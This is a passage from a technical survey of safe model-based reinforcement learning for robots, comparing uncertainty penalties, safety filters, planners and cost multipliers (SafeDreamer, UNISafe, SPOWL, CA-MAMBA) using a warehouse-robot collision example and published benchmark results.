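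| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, one head predicts a high risk and another a lower one, and the penalty makes the policy give these predictions more weight than averaging would. In the second row, none of the heads was trained on such an event, and all five predict zero. No value of κ changes that, just as no multiplier changed the policy in the one-step problem with the shortcut. The third row could represent a corner from which a worker steps out half the time. The heads agree because they were trained on many such cases, but the risk is still high.

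Resampling helps only if the log contains the event. Suppose it holds exactly one collision with a kneeling person, and each head trains on as many episodes as the log contains, drawn at random with replacement. Each head has about a 37% chance of missing the collision. The chance that at least one of the five heads trains on it and at least one does not is about 89%, so the heads will probably disagree on similar scenes. Resampling whole episodes is important because if the program resampled single steps and the collision lasted five steps, nearly every head would train on some of it.

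If the training data contain no such collision, the networks can disagree about it only because their different initialisations make them extrapolate differently. A designer can encourage this disagreement by adding a fixed random function to each network's output, which training cancels out only near the data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compares several estimators on a synthetic curve-fitting task and finds that the choice of random function affects how well calibrated the uncertainty is. However, the networks usually all take the same latent state as input, so if that state omits the forklift's forks, all five receive the same input as they would for an empty aisle.

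The penalty also adds up over uneventful steps. If the heads disagree by 0.002 on each ordinary step, κ = 2 adds 0.06 to the cost of a 15-step rollout, eight times the robot's real average of 0.0075. A designer therefore needs to compare the penalty on ordinary steps with the real cost before choosing κ.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) attached an uncertainty estimate directly to the collision prediction. They trained an ensemble to predict collisions from camera images and other raw sensor data. Their robots, a real quadrotor and a radio-controlled car, moved cautiously until the predictions became more certain, so early collisions happened only at low speed. For the warehouse robot, slowing from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second would cut the stopping distance from 0.96 to 0.30 metres and the impact energy to a quarter.

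### Bayesian world models and pessimistic costs

A Bayesian world model has a probability distribution over its weights θ instead of a single set. Given the data D, this distribution is

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

where p(θ) describes which weights were plausible before training. Computing it exactly is impossible for a large network, so programs approximate it and draw a few sets of weights. Each draw is a complete simulator that fits the data reasonably well. An ensemble is a cruder version of the same thing. Another approximation, dropout, randomly switches off parts of one network and repeats the prediction.

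LAMBDA, the agent in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), applied this to a world model with cost critics and learned multipliers. It estimates the total reward and the total cost under several sampled models θⱼ and takes the highest value of each:

$$\hat J_r = \max_j J_r(\theta_j), \qquad \hat J_c = \max_j J_c(\theta_j).$$

A policy can be trained on an optimistic estimate of reward, which encourages exploration, and a pessimistic estimate of cost, taken as the highest value predicted by several sampled models. Suppose five models predict 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20 collisions per shift, and the limit is 0.1. The average of 0.066 meets the limit, but the highest value does not, so training makes the policy more careful. Sampling more models tends to increase this caution, since the maximum of twenty predictions is usually higher than the maximum of five.

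The Conservative and Adaptive Penalty method (CAP), from the same period, adds an uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost and adjusts its coefficient during training. In simplified form, the update is

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(C_{\text{real}} - d)\big\},$$

where C_real is the cost measured in the environment, d is the limit and η is a step size. If the robot has 0.3 collisions per shift against a limit of 0.1, κ rises. When collisions fall below the limit, κ falls too, which keeps the robot from becoming needlessly timid. The adjustment can make up for an underestimated uncertainty, but not for an uncertainty of zero.

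### Shortening rollouts and directing exploration

The program can also stop using the model where it is unreliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues cut a rollout under either of two conditions, when the disagreement on a single step exceeds a threshold, or when the information lost since the start exceeds a second one. They justify this with a bound on how far the model can overestimate the total reward. Leaving discounting aside, the bound grows with

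$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{t} \epsilon = \frac{(T+1)(T+2)}{2}\,\epsilon ,$$

where ε is the worst one-step error in the region where the program uses the model. Cutting a rollout from 15 steps to 5 lowers the bound eightfold, from 120ε to 15ε. Staying where the worst error is an eighth as large has the same effect and keeps the longer view.

Cutting a rollout short does not by itself train the policy to avoid the place where it ended. If every imagined trip towards a kneeling person stops two metres before her, the policy trains on neither a false clear path past her nor a collision. Whether it learns to avoid her then depends on the critics' estimates at the last remaining state. For safe exploration, Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore count leaving the region where the model is reliable as a failure.

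Uncertainty can also be used to attract the agent to unfamiliar places, where new data would improve the model most. *UBP2* (2026) describes both uses. MOPO, which learns from fixed recordings, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, while RUNE adds a bonus for it. *UBP2* itself combines predicted reward and several uncertainties in one planning score. For the warehouse robot, the bonus belongs in the simulator, where it can lead to unrecorded kinds of collision. The penalty belongs in the warehouse, because a bonus there would send the real robot towards the situations its model is least certain about.

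### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues build this rule into a latent safety filter, whose value V is negative when the robot can no longer avoid failure. Their method, UNISafe, replaces the output ℓ of the failure classifier with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\, \ell,\; b\,(\epsilon - u) \big\},$$

where u is the disagreement on the step that led to the state, ε is a threshold and b is a positive scale. Suppose the classifier gives an apparently empty aisle a safe 0.8, but u is 1.5 and ε is 1. With b = 1, ℓ̃ is −0.5, so the recursion for V treats the state as a failure.

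The disagreement has to be measured on the transition between states, because the predicted state alone can look normal. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. When the car drove into that region in a rollout, the model abruptly moved it to a safe place elsewhere, so the resulting state looked familiar.

To set the threshold, they use conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cut-off from held-out data with a guaranteed error rate. With 99 held-out trips from the warehouse, it would work like this:

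1. Compute u on every step of each trip.
2. For each trip, note the value that only a small share of its steps exceed, for example 0.1%.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest as ε.

If a new trip comes from the same conditions, the chance that more than 0.1% of its steps exceed ε is at most 5%. The share in step 2 has to be small because, at ten decisions per second, even 5% of steps would mean a false alarm every two seconds. The guarantee limits only how often the filter flags normal driving as new on such trips, so the filter could still miss any number of hazards.

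In a test where the training data contained no failures, the filter identified 95% of the simulated car's unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, so the method is quite sensitive to the threshold.

A harder test had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top one stayed on. The world model learned from camera images and joint readings, using 3,000 recordings that included failures. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

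| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only, so every failure is unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and high variance of the ensemble's means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Known failures and unfamiliar states each helped, and combining them prevented more failures than either alone but interfered more with the arm. The filter with u overrode about 38% of the arm's actions. The plain variance in the last row prevented slightly more failures but stopped the arm from finishing in more than a quarter of runs.

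Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that played Jenga, with 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known failures. They caution that UNISafe does not guarantee a failure rate of zero, and that the model can be wrong about situations the ensemble classifies as familiar.

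### A walking robot trained on recordings without falls

The case for an uncertainty penalty is strongest when a robot has only recordings of good behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used such recordings to train a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. An expert policy walked the real robot for about an hour, producing 180,000 steps with no falls or collisions. An ensemble of five models then learned to predict the robot's sensor readings, 45 numbers such as joint angles, speeds and torques. A new policy trained in this ensemble on the reward minus λ times the models' disagreement, and afterwards walked on the real robot.

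In simulation, a penalty of λ = 1 worked best. When the penalty was too small, the policy exploited the model's errors and the robot collided or failed to walk. At λ = 2 and above, the robot often stood still. The penalised method beat versions without an uncertainty estimate across a simulated arm, humanoid and quadruped, most clearly in walking.

The first version of the paper includes a video of the hardware test but gives no scores or failure rates for it. Li and colleagues also write that the penalty alone did not make training fully stable, because the real recordings lacked labels for contact between the legs and the ground. They recommend adding simulated data with these labels. The January 2026 revision reports tests on a real quadruped and a real humanoid, with better results than both model-free methods and world models without uncertainty estimates.

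Frauenknecht and colleagues describe similar successes from their own group. The Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction, learned to race with Infoprop and outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. In another project, a learned filter designed to avoid both failures and uncertain regions reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that limit expected cost. Like ANYmal's world model, these models predict measured states directly, so they have no images to compress.

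### A penalty that may have raised collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reports the opposite result. A simulated robot with a 32-beam laser scanner crossed a 10 m × 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner sampled 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest sum of distance to the goal, effort and λ times a risk term. Wang changed only the risk term, not the model or planner, and ran 200 episodes for each setting. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision and how well each signal separated collisions from safe states.

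| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor trained on past labels | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | not given |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The rise from 26% to 34% may be due to chance, which would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve if the episodes were independent. Wang used the same starting positions for every setting, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of this difference. The evidence for a difference between the uncertainty penalty (34%) and the trained collision predictor (14%) is much stronger. It is reasonable to conclude that the penalty failed to help, but not yet that it does harm.

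Wang attributes the failure to where the model was uncertain. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, which the model could predict accurately once the scanner had detected them. Penalizing disagreement therefore gave the planner little incentive to avoid them. Disagreement was also a poor signal in the CARLA study by Kwon and colleagues, where it detected obstacles no better than chance.

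The alternatives had an advantage in this arena, where a collision is defined as a distance below a fixed value. The distance term used the obstacles' current positions, so its AUC of 1.00 is unsurprising. A robot with a camera but no distance sensor would not have this signal. Some published details are also hard to reconcile. Without a risk term, the paper's four world models had collision rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%, none of which matches the baseline of 26%. It is also unclear how the collision predictor could reach 0.97, since its inputs are the robot's own position, speed and action, and the obstacles are in new places in every episode.

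Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and harm begins at a sharp boundary, such as a warehouse with blind corners and hard shelving. Wang accepts that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in fully observable tasks with smooth motion.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Wang compared disagreement with danger, while Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined whether disagreement in a Dreamer-type model even tracks the model's own errors. Two of them, Frauenknecht and Trimpe, also wrote the favourable account of state-based models above, so the two papers do not come from opposing groups.

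Berger and colleagues trained the world model on four simulated control tasks, in which the agent had to swing up a pole or make a two-dimensional body run or hop. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. An ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state.

1. For each run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest.
2. From each state, they simulated ten rollouts of 50 steps, with the policy choosing the actions.
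3. An extra head translated each latent state back into the positions of the body's parts.
4. They carried out the same actions in the real simulator from the same start and measured the average difference in position.

From familiar starts, the position error grew along the rollout while disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the error remained. When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar starts improved. This suggests that the problem comes from simulating many steps without correction, which is how Dreamer trains its policy.

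Berger and colleagues plotted the latent states on a two-dimensional map and found that rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards regions that were common in training. On a similar running task, the predictions of a state-based ensemble instead became unstable and its disagreement rose, so the error was easy to detect. Berger and colleagues call the map a qualitative observation, but the effect appeared on all four tasks and with both kinds of latent state they tried.

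The model also overestimated reward during these rollouts. The familiar regions mostly came from a policy that was already good at the task, so rollouts that drifted back to them moved towards success. In the warehouse, most recorded trips end without a collision. A rollout that begins with an unfamiliar shape in the aisle might turn into an ordinary trip within a few steps, and all five networks would make the same prediction.

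Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, and extreme states tend to lead to less extreme ones, so some of the fall in disagreement would probably happen without any attraction. This does not explain the familiar starts, where error grew but disagreement did not. They present the results in graphs, without summary figures for the size of the effect, and none of the tasks had a safety cost. Their rollouts were more than three times as long as DreamerV3's 15 steps, so the error within a normal training rollout would be smaller.

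### Why the results differ

Uncertainty about the next state is a different quantity from the probability of harm. Suppose five models predict the gap between the robot and a shelf after two manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Predicted gaps in metres | Disagreement | Models that predict contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an open, little-used hall | 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.57 m | 0 of 5 |
| Squeeze past a familiar shelf | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | 0.015 m | 2 of 5 |

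The hall has nearly forty times the disagreement and no risk, so a penalty on disagreement steers the robot toward the shelf. Converting each prediction into a cost before comparing them fixes this. In the hall, all five costs are 0. At the shelf, they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a disagreement of 0.49. A penalty on this cost would send the robot through the hall.

One-step disagreement also does not measure the error over a whole rollout. If all five networks overestimate the gap by 2 centimetres per step, their predictions match at every step, but after 15 steps the predicted gap is off by 30 centimetres. Adding up the disagreement, as Infoprop does, cannot reveal an error that the networks share. It also cannot detect that the prior has dropped the worker, because after that step the networks all predict an empty aisle.

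UNISafe partly avoids this problem. Its value depends on the worst step of the rollout, so a brief jump in disagreement still affects it after the rollout returns to familiar states. This could explain why UNISafe worked with a latent world model of a type for which Berger and colleagues found disagreement unreliable. It would still not detect a slow drift in which disagreement never crosses the threshold.

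Those who use uncertainty penalties can reply that they would not choose the conditions that caused the failures. The penalty worked for ANYmal because the recordings contained no falls, so states close to a fall were unfamiliar and avoiding unfamiliar states kept the robot upright. The model was also state-based, predicting 45 measured quantities, and such models tend to become visibly unstable when they leave their data. Frauenknecht and colleagues themselves write that latent models behave fundamentally differently and that few people have studied their uncertainty.

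This reply is convincing when its two conditions hold, but the warehouse robot meets neither completely. It sees through a camera, and its log contains 500 collisions. As the model gets better at predicting those collisions, the networks disagree less about them, so a penalty on disagreement weakens where the data are good. The cost head has to handle scrapes and trolleys, and uncertainty can at most add protection in cases like the kneeling person. The block-pulling results support this division, since failures were lowest when the filter used both.

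### Checks before relying on an uncertainty signal

A designer can test the signal on recorded data and in a simulator before it influences the real robot.

1. Leave out one kind of collision. Train the ensemble without the 50 collisions with trolleys, then compare its disagreement before those collisions with its disagreement on ordinary steps. If there is no difference, the ensemble will probably not react to the kneeling person either. This is the most direct test, because it imitates the gap in the data that the signal is supposed to reveal.

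2. Compare the signal with real collisions. Wang suggests rejecting any risk signal with an AUC below 0.65 on held-out labels. For rare events this is too lenient. If the signal's values for collisions and safe steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.65 means finding about 4% of collisions at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A signal meant only for unfamiliar hazards should face this test on the collisions from the first check.

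3. Separate the results by place. An average over the whole warehouse can hide a signal that works beside shelves and fails beside moving people, as in Wang's arena.

4. Follow the signal along a rollout. Simulate 1, 5, 10 and 15 steps with the recorded actions, and compare the disagreement with the real error at each length. The unfamiliar starting states should come from something known to be new, such as a rearranged hall. If the designer picks them by their disagreement, a later fall is hard to interpret.

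5. Try several coefficients, including zero. Run each from the same starting positions in the simulator and count both collisions and deliveries. A coefficient that reduces collisions only because the robot stands still has not solved the problem. It also makes sense to include a simple rival, such as a penalty on distance from the laser scanner, because an elaborate ensemble that does worse than this is not worth its computing time.

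6. Repeat the comparison after deployment. As new data arrive, disagreement falls in places the robot visits often, whether or not they have become safer, and the threshold that once separated new situations from routine ones may no longer do so.

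## Choosing actions with the predicted cost

Predicting a collision helps prevent it only if the prediction changes what the robot does. The agent can use predicted cost to compare plans before each action or to train a policy in advance. Both methods search for behaviour that the model rates highly, and this search tends to find behaviour that leads to collisions the model fails to predict.

### Planning before each action

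Huang and colleagues built both methods into SafeDreamer. Its planner goes through these steps at every decision.

1. The encoder computes the latent state from the current observation.
2. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from bell curves.
3. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
4. The planner keeps the sequences that meet the cost limit and ranks them by reward. If too few meet it, the planner ranks all the sequences by cost alone.
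5. It moves the bell curves towards the best sequences and returns to step 2, for six rounds in total.
6. The agent draws a sequence from the final curves, carries out its first action and plans again.

A limit of 2 collisions per 1,000-step episode works out to 0.03 per 15-step plan, so the planner rejects a plan if its predicted chance of a collision is above about 3%. Simulating the 45,000 steps needed for each decision may be too slow for a robot that decides ten times a second.

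### Training a policy in imagination

A trained policy can choose an action almost immediately, because the search took place during training. SafeDreamer trains its policy on 15-step imagined rollouts to maximise reward minus a penalty. If Δ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is

$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \beta\Delta + \dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \beta + \mu\Delta \ge 0 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\beta^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

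Here β is the multiplier and μ is a positive coefficient that never decreases. After each update, β becomes β + μΔ, or zero if that is negative. If β is 0.5, μ is 1 and the cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, the penalty is 0.12 and β rises to 0.7. The squared term penalizes a large excess heavily even before β has grown.

The better method depended on the task. The planner earned more reward than the trained policy on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could respond to the latest predictions. On a box-pushing task, the robot did best by wedging its head into a gap in the box. The trained policy learned this technique, but the planners had difficulty finding it with a limited number of short plans.

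### Harm beyond the planning horizon

The warehouse robot drives only 1.8 metres in 15 steps. Suppose a plan is harmless for those 15 steps but leaves the robot heading for a blind corner, where it has a 20% risk of a collision ten steps later. The predicted costs within the plan add up to zero. A cost critic adds an estimate of what comes afterwards. SafeDreamer combines the two by working backwards from the last imagined state:

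$$C_t = \hat c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C_{t+1}\big], \qquad C_H = V_c(s_H).$$

V_c is the critic's estimate, H is the last step, and λ, here 0.95, sets how much the result relies on the rollout rather than the critic. With an accurate critic and SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the plan that leads to the corner has a cost of about 0.19 instead of 0.

Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model but had no cost critic. It struggled to stay safe around the moving obstacles in a button-pressing task. They attribute this to its short horizon, though it also compared only 150 plans per round, so too little search may have contributed. A better event predictor would not have helped, because the simulator's predictions were already exact.

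Latyshev and colleagues compared planning with and without a critic in SPOWL, an agent that plans three steps ahead. Without the critic, the planner could detect hazards too late, and it stayed safe only with a very low cost threshold, which also reduced reward considerably. With the critic, the agent explored little at first. Cost estimates started high because the untrained policy was unsafe, so hardly any plan met the threshold until the estimates fell.

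SPOWL therefore uses a moving threshold. It simulates plans from its current policy, averages their reward and cost, and looks for plans that match or improve on both averages. It then carries out a plan's first action only if the critics' estimates of reward and cost are no worse for that action than for the policy's own.

The critic can also repeat the cost head's mistakes. SafeDreamer trains its critic on imagined costs, so any collision the cost head misses is also absent from the critic's training data. SPOWL trains its cost critic on recorded costs, which include every collision in the buffer, but the critic's predictions still depend on what the latent state contains.

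Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, also use the probability that the policy will ever reach an unsafe state:

$$u^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_t \mathbb{1}\{s_t \text{ is unsafe}\}\Big].$$

If the robot hits a shelf and stays wedged for five steps, the expected cost includes all five steps, but this probability treats the collision as one event. Their policy maximises reward in states with a predicted future cost of zero. In all other states, it ignores reward and acts to return to safety. Trained networks seldom output exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs some tolerance.

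### How the search finds missed collisions

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans, 50 of which are unsafe but earn more reward than any safe plan. The cost head misses each unsafe plan with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one unsafe plan passes as safe is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%,$$

and the planner then picks such a plan, because it has the highest reward of all the plans that look safe. A plan chosen at random would be unsafe and undetected only 0.1% of the time. The cost head has a recall of 98% in both cases, but choosing the highest-ranked plan makes a missed collision about 640 times as likely.

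Searching more plans raises the chance that the head misses at least one unsafe plan. With 2,000 plans, 100 of them unsafe, that chance rises to 87%. To keep it at 1% with 50 unsafe plans, the head could miss only about 1 unsafe plan in 5,000.

Policy training has the same effect over many updates. An action that causes a collision the model fails to predict earns reward without any predicted cost, so training makes the policy choose it more often. Raising the multiplier does not help, as in the one-step problem with the shortcut.

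The calculation assumes that the head misses each unsafe plan independently, but it is more likely to miss similar plans together. If it does not recognise a kneeling person, it will probably miss every plan that drives through her. Suppose this happens in 2% of scenes and the head detects every unsafe plan in the rest. The chance of choosing an unsafe plan is then 2% instead of 64%. Replanning after each action may well correct an independent miss, because the head makes new predictions, but it won't correct a shared miss, because the head makes the same mistake at every step until the robot hits her.

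### Making missed collisions harder to exploit

SPOWL's planner uses the highest cost predicted by an ensemble of cost heads. If five heads each miss 2% of unsafe plans independently, all five will almost never miss the same plan. But if all five share half of their misses, the chance that at least one of 50 unsafe plans gets through falls only from 64% with a single head to about 39%. Using the highest prediction also adds false alarms. If each head wrongly flags 1% of safe plans, the five together could reject up to 5% of them.

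The planner can also test small variations of the plan it has chosen. For example, it could make ten copies with slightly different steering and reject the plan if the head flags any of them. This catches isolated misses with only ten extra rollouts, but it won't catch a miss that the copies share.

Another option is to restrict the search to familiar behaviour. Cao and colleagues limit how far the policy may move from the behaviour in their recordings. This leaves the policy fewer unfamiliar plans to exploit, but it also excludes good plans that nobody has recorded.

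Correcting shared misses requires new information. Developers can run the highest-ranked plans in an independent simulator, add the collisions the model missed to the training data, and repeat the search with the updated model. On the robot, a laser scanner that triggers the brakes can compensate for some of the camera's mistakes. The scanner only helps with hazards it can detect, so detecting the forklift's forks below its beam would still require another sensor.

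### Setting the multiplier

The multiplier can respond to the cost that the model imagines or to the cost that the agent incurs in the real environment. The usual update is

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \beta + \alpha\,(C-d)\},$$

where C is the cost of an episode, d is the limit and α is the step size. Shmueli and Shperberg compared several rules in CA-MAMBA, their world-model agent for teams, on a StarCraft battle called 8m, with eight soldiers on each side. Cost was the number of soldiers the team lost, plus any survivors if it failed to defeat the enemy. The limit was zero. The table shows averages over three runs after about 100,000 interactions.

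| How the multiplier is set | Final multiplier | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0, so cost has no influence | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID control on measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

A multiplier of 1 reduced cost by two thirds compared with ignoring the predicted cost, so the model's cost predictions contained useful information. The three rules' averages of 2.49, 2.05 and 1.75 differ by 0.30 to 0.74, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.20 to 0.43. With only three runs per rule, the experiment suggests a ranking but does not firmly establish it.

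No rule met the cost limit of zero. The learned multiplier also rose slowly. The agent updates it four times per battle with a step size of 0.00001, so a battle with a cost of 5 adds only 0.0002. At that rate, the multiplier would take 5,000 battles to reach 1.

PID control sets the multiplier from the current excess cost, its running total and its latest change. With settings chosen for a different benchmark, it raised the multiplier above 8 within the first 600 interactions, before the team had learned to win. The high multiplier made the soldiers avoid combat until time ran out, which gave them the maximum cost of 8.

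On HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, using measured cost gave an average final cost of 16.6, below the cost limit of 25. Using imagined cost gave an average of 87.0, and only one of three runs met the limit. With a tighter cost limit of 5, using measured cost gave 18.2, which exceeded the limit. A fixed multiplier of 1 gave average costs of 0.6 and 2.4 in two sets of three runs, with about the same reward.

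The argument for updating the multiplier from measured cost is that the agent's real behaviour has to meet the limit. If the model predicts too little cost, as CA-MAMBA's usually did, a multiplier updated from its predictions stops rising while the real cost is still above the limit.

Adjusting the multiplier with measured cost is less practical when events are rare. Suppose the robot collides on average once in 20,000 steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 0.02 collisions per episode. About 95% of episodes contain no collision, so the multiplier falls slightly after most episodes and jumps after a few. It would take about 220 episodes, with about 11 collisions, to show clearly that the collision rate was above the limit and not just high by chance. A designer could instead start the multiplier at 1 and adjust it using measured cost averaged over many episodes in an independent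 simulator. Starting at 1 worked in two of three HalfCheetah runs under the tight limit.

CA-MAMBA rescales the estimated effects of actions on reward and on cost to the same spread within each batch, so its fixed multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight. The rescaling also cancels any error that multiplies all predicted costs by the same factor. When collisions are rare, however, a batch may contain no imagined collisions. The predicted costs in that batch then differ only by small errors, and the rescaling gives these errors as much influence as real differences in risk.

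### Results of complete agents

Many tests of these agents use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five of these tasks with camera images, using two million training steps and five runs per experiment. Its trained policy earned about as much reward as the earlier Bayesian agent LAMBDA, at 94.3% lower cost. The cost of Safe SLAC, another model-based agent with a multiplier, stopped falling after it reached a certain level. In two tasks with sensor readings instead of images, model-free methods reduced cost but earned little reward.

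SafeDreamer also did well against DreamerV3, which ignores cost. In a racing game with a cost of 1 for every step on which a wheel skids, SafeDreamer scored 763 with an average cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 scored 775 with a cost of 580. On a Formula One track, SafeDreamer reduced the cost from DreamerV3's 56.4 to 0.43 but earned 21% less reward.

Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks for five million steps, with sensor readings as input. They ran SafeDreamer on the same inputs, along with TD-MPC2, a world-model agent that does not use cost and on which SPOWL's model is based. Each cell shows the final reward and cost per episode.

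| Robot and task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point, goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point, push | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Doggo, goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
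| Ant, goal | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task, but SafeDreamer had a lower final cost on five of the seven. Some of those low costs are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that earns almost no reward may hardly be moving. The Ant comparison is unfair because SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and Ant episodes can end sooner. SafeDreamer's main results come from image inputs, so they don't conflict directly with these.

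Cao and colleagues used a version of SafeDreamer's world model on a real robot arm. They first trained a policy on recordings, then continued training on the arm. There, the agent chose between actions from the old policy and a new one by their estimated value, so the old policy remained available while the new one learned. They report nearly zero cost in simulation and say the arm adapted to unfamiliar safety zones after a few trials. This is encouraging for adaptation but provides little evidence about rare failures, since even ten trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

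In 2026 results on three simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times the reward of two model-free methods after a million interactions. All the methods met the limit on average. With its standard multiplier, CA-MAMBA exceeded much tighter limits of 0.2 to 5 on all three robots. The stronger model-free method met these limits but needed ten times as many interactions.

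### What the differences show about event prediction

Most of these comparisons change several parts of the agent at once:

| Comparison | What changed | What could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer and LAMBDA | The Dreamer version, the networks and the training method | Any of these, including better prediction |
| SafeDreamer's planner and a planner with the true simulator | The model, the critic and the number of plans | The critic or more search, but not better prediction |
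| CA-MAMBA with a multiplier of 1 and of 0 | The weight on predicted cost | The use of cost predictions |
| SPOWL with plans alone, its policy alone, or both | The way the agent chooses actions | Planning and switching |
| CA-MAMBA and model-free methods at equal interactions | Nearly everything | Faster learning of the task, plus the use of cost |

The best evidence that prediction matters comes from SafeDreamer's tests without image reconstruction and with a larger latent state, though those changes can also affect the policy. In contrast, when Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, safety did not improve and reward fell. The inputs may explain the difference, since SafeDreamer has to detect hazards in an image, while SPOWL's sensors measure the distance to them directly.

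None of these comparisons measures event recall alongside final cost. A useful experiment would keep the planner, critic and multiplier the same, change only the training of the cost head, and measure both.

### Violations during training

An agent can reach a low cost by the end of training after committing many violations along the way, so the table gives the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training in the SPOWL experiments.

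| Robot and task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal 1 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Point, goal 2 | 28.0 | 22.1 | 164.1 |
| Point, push | 10.3 | 7.1 | 35.3 |
| Point, buttons | 26.9 | 15.9 | 121.9 |
| Car, goal | 11.3 | 12.7 | 56.3 |
| Doggo, goal | 28.6 | 26.0 | 65.9 |
| Ant, goal | 27.5 | 21.8 | 68.2 |

On the easiest goal task, SPOWL's final cost was 1.5 per episode, but its total cost over five million training steps was about 66,500. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training and want to reduce them in future work.

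A method that learns from fewer steps can still be less safe per step. On one walking robot, CA-MAMBA accumulated a cost of about 23,000 over a million steps, while a model-free method accumulated 93,000 over ten million. But the model-free method had the lower total over the first million. In that period, CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded the cost limit by about 14,500 in total, while the model-free method's episodes barely exceeded it. CA-MAMBA's multiplier was still rising from zero while its robot learned to run faster.

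### How rare the benchmark events are

Costs are common in these benchmarks. TD-MPC2's average cost was 35 to 164 per 1,000 steps, about 70 to 330 times the warehouse robot's 0.5. At the lowest of these rates, a batch of 1,024 steps would contain a total cost of about 36, compared with about 0.5 for the warehouse robot. These figures don't count separate incidents, because a robot that stays in a hazard incurs a cost on every step.

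The other benchmarks also test whether an agent can learn to avoid frequent harm. In the StarCraft battle, the real cost was 0.083 per step. When CA-MAMBA ignored cost on HalfCheetah, its cost averaged 400 to 474 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot was speeding almost half the time.

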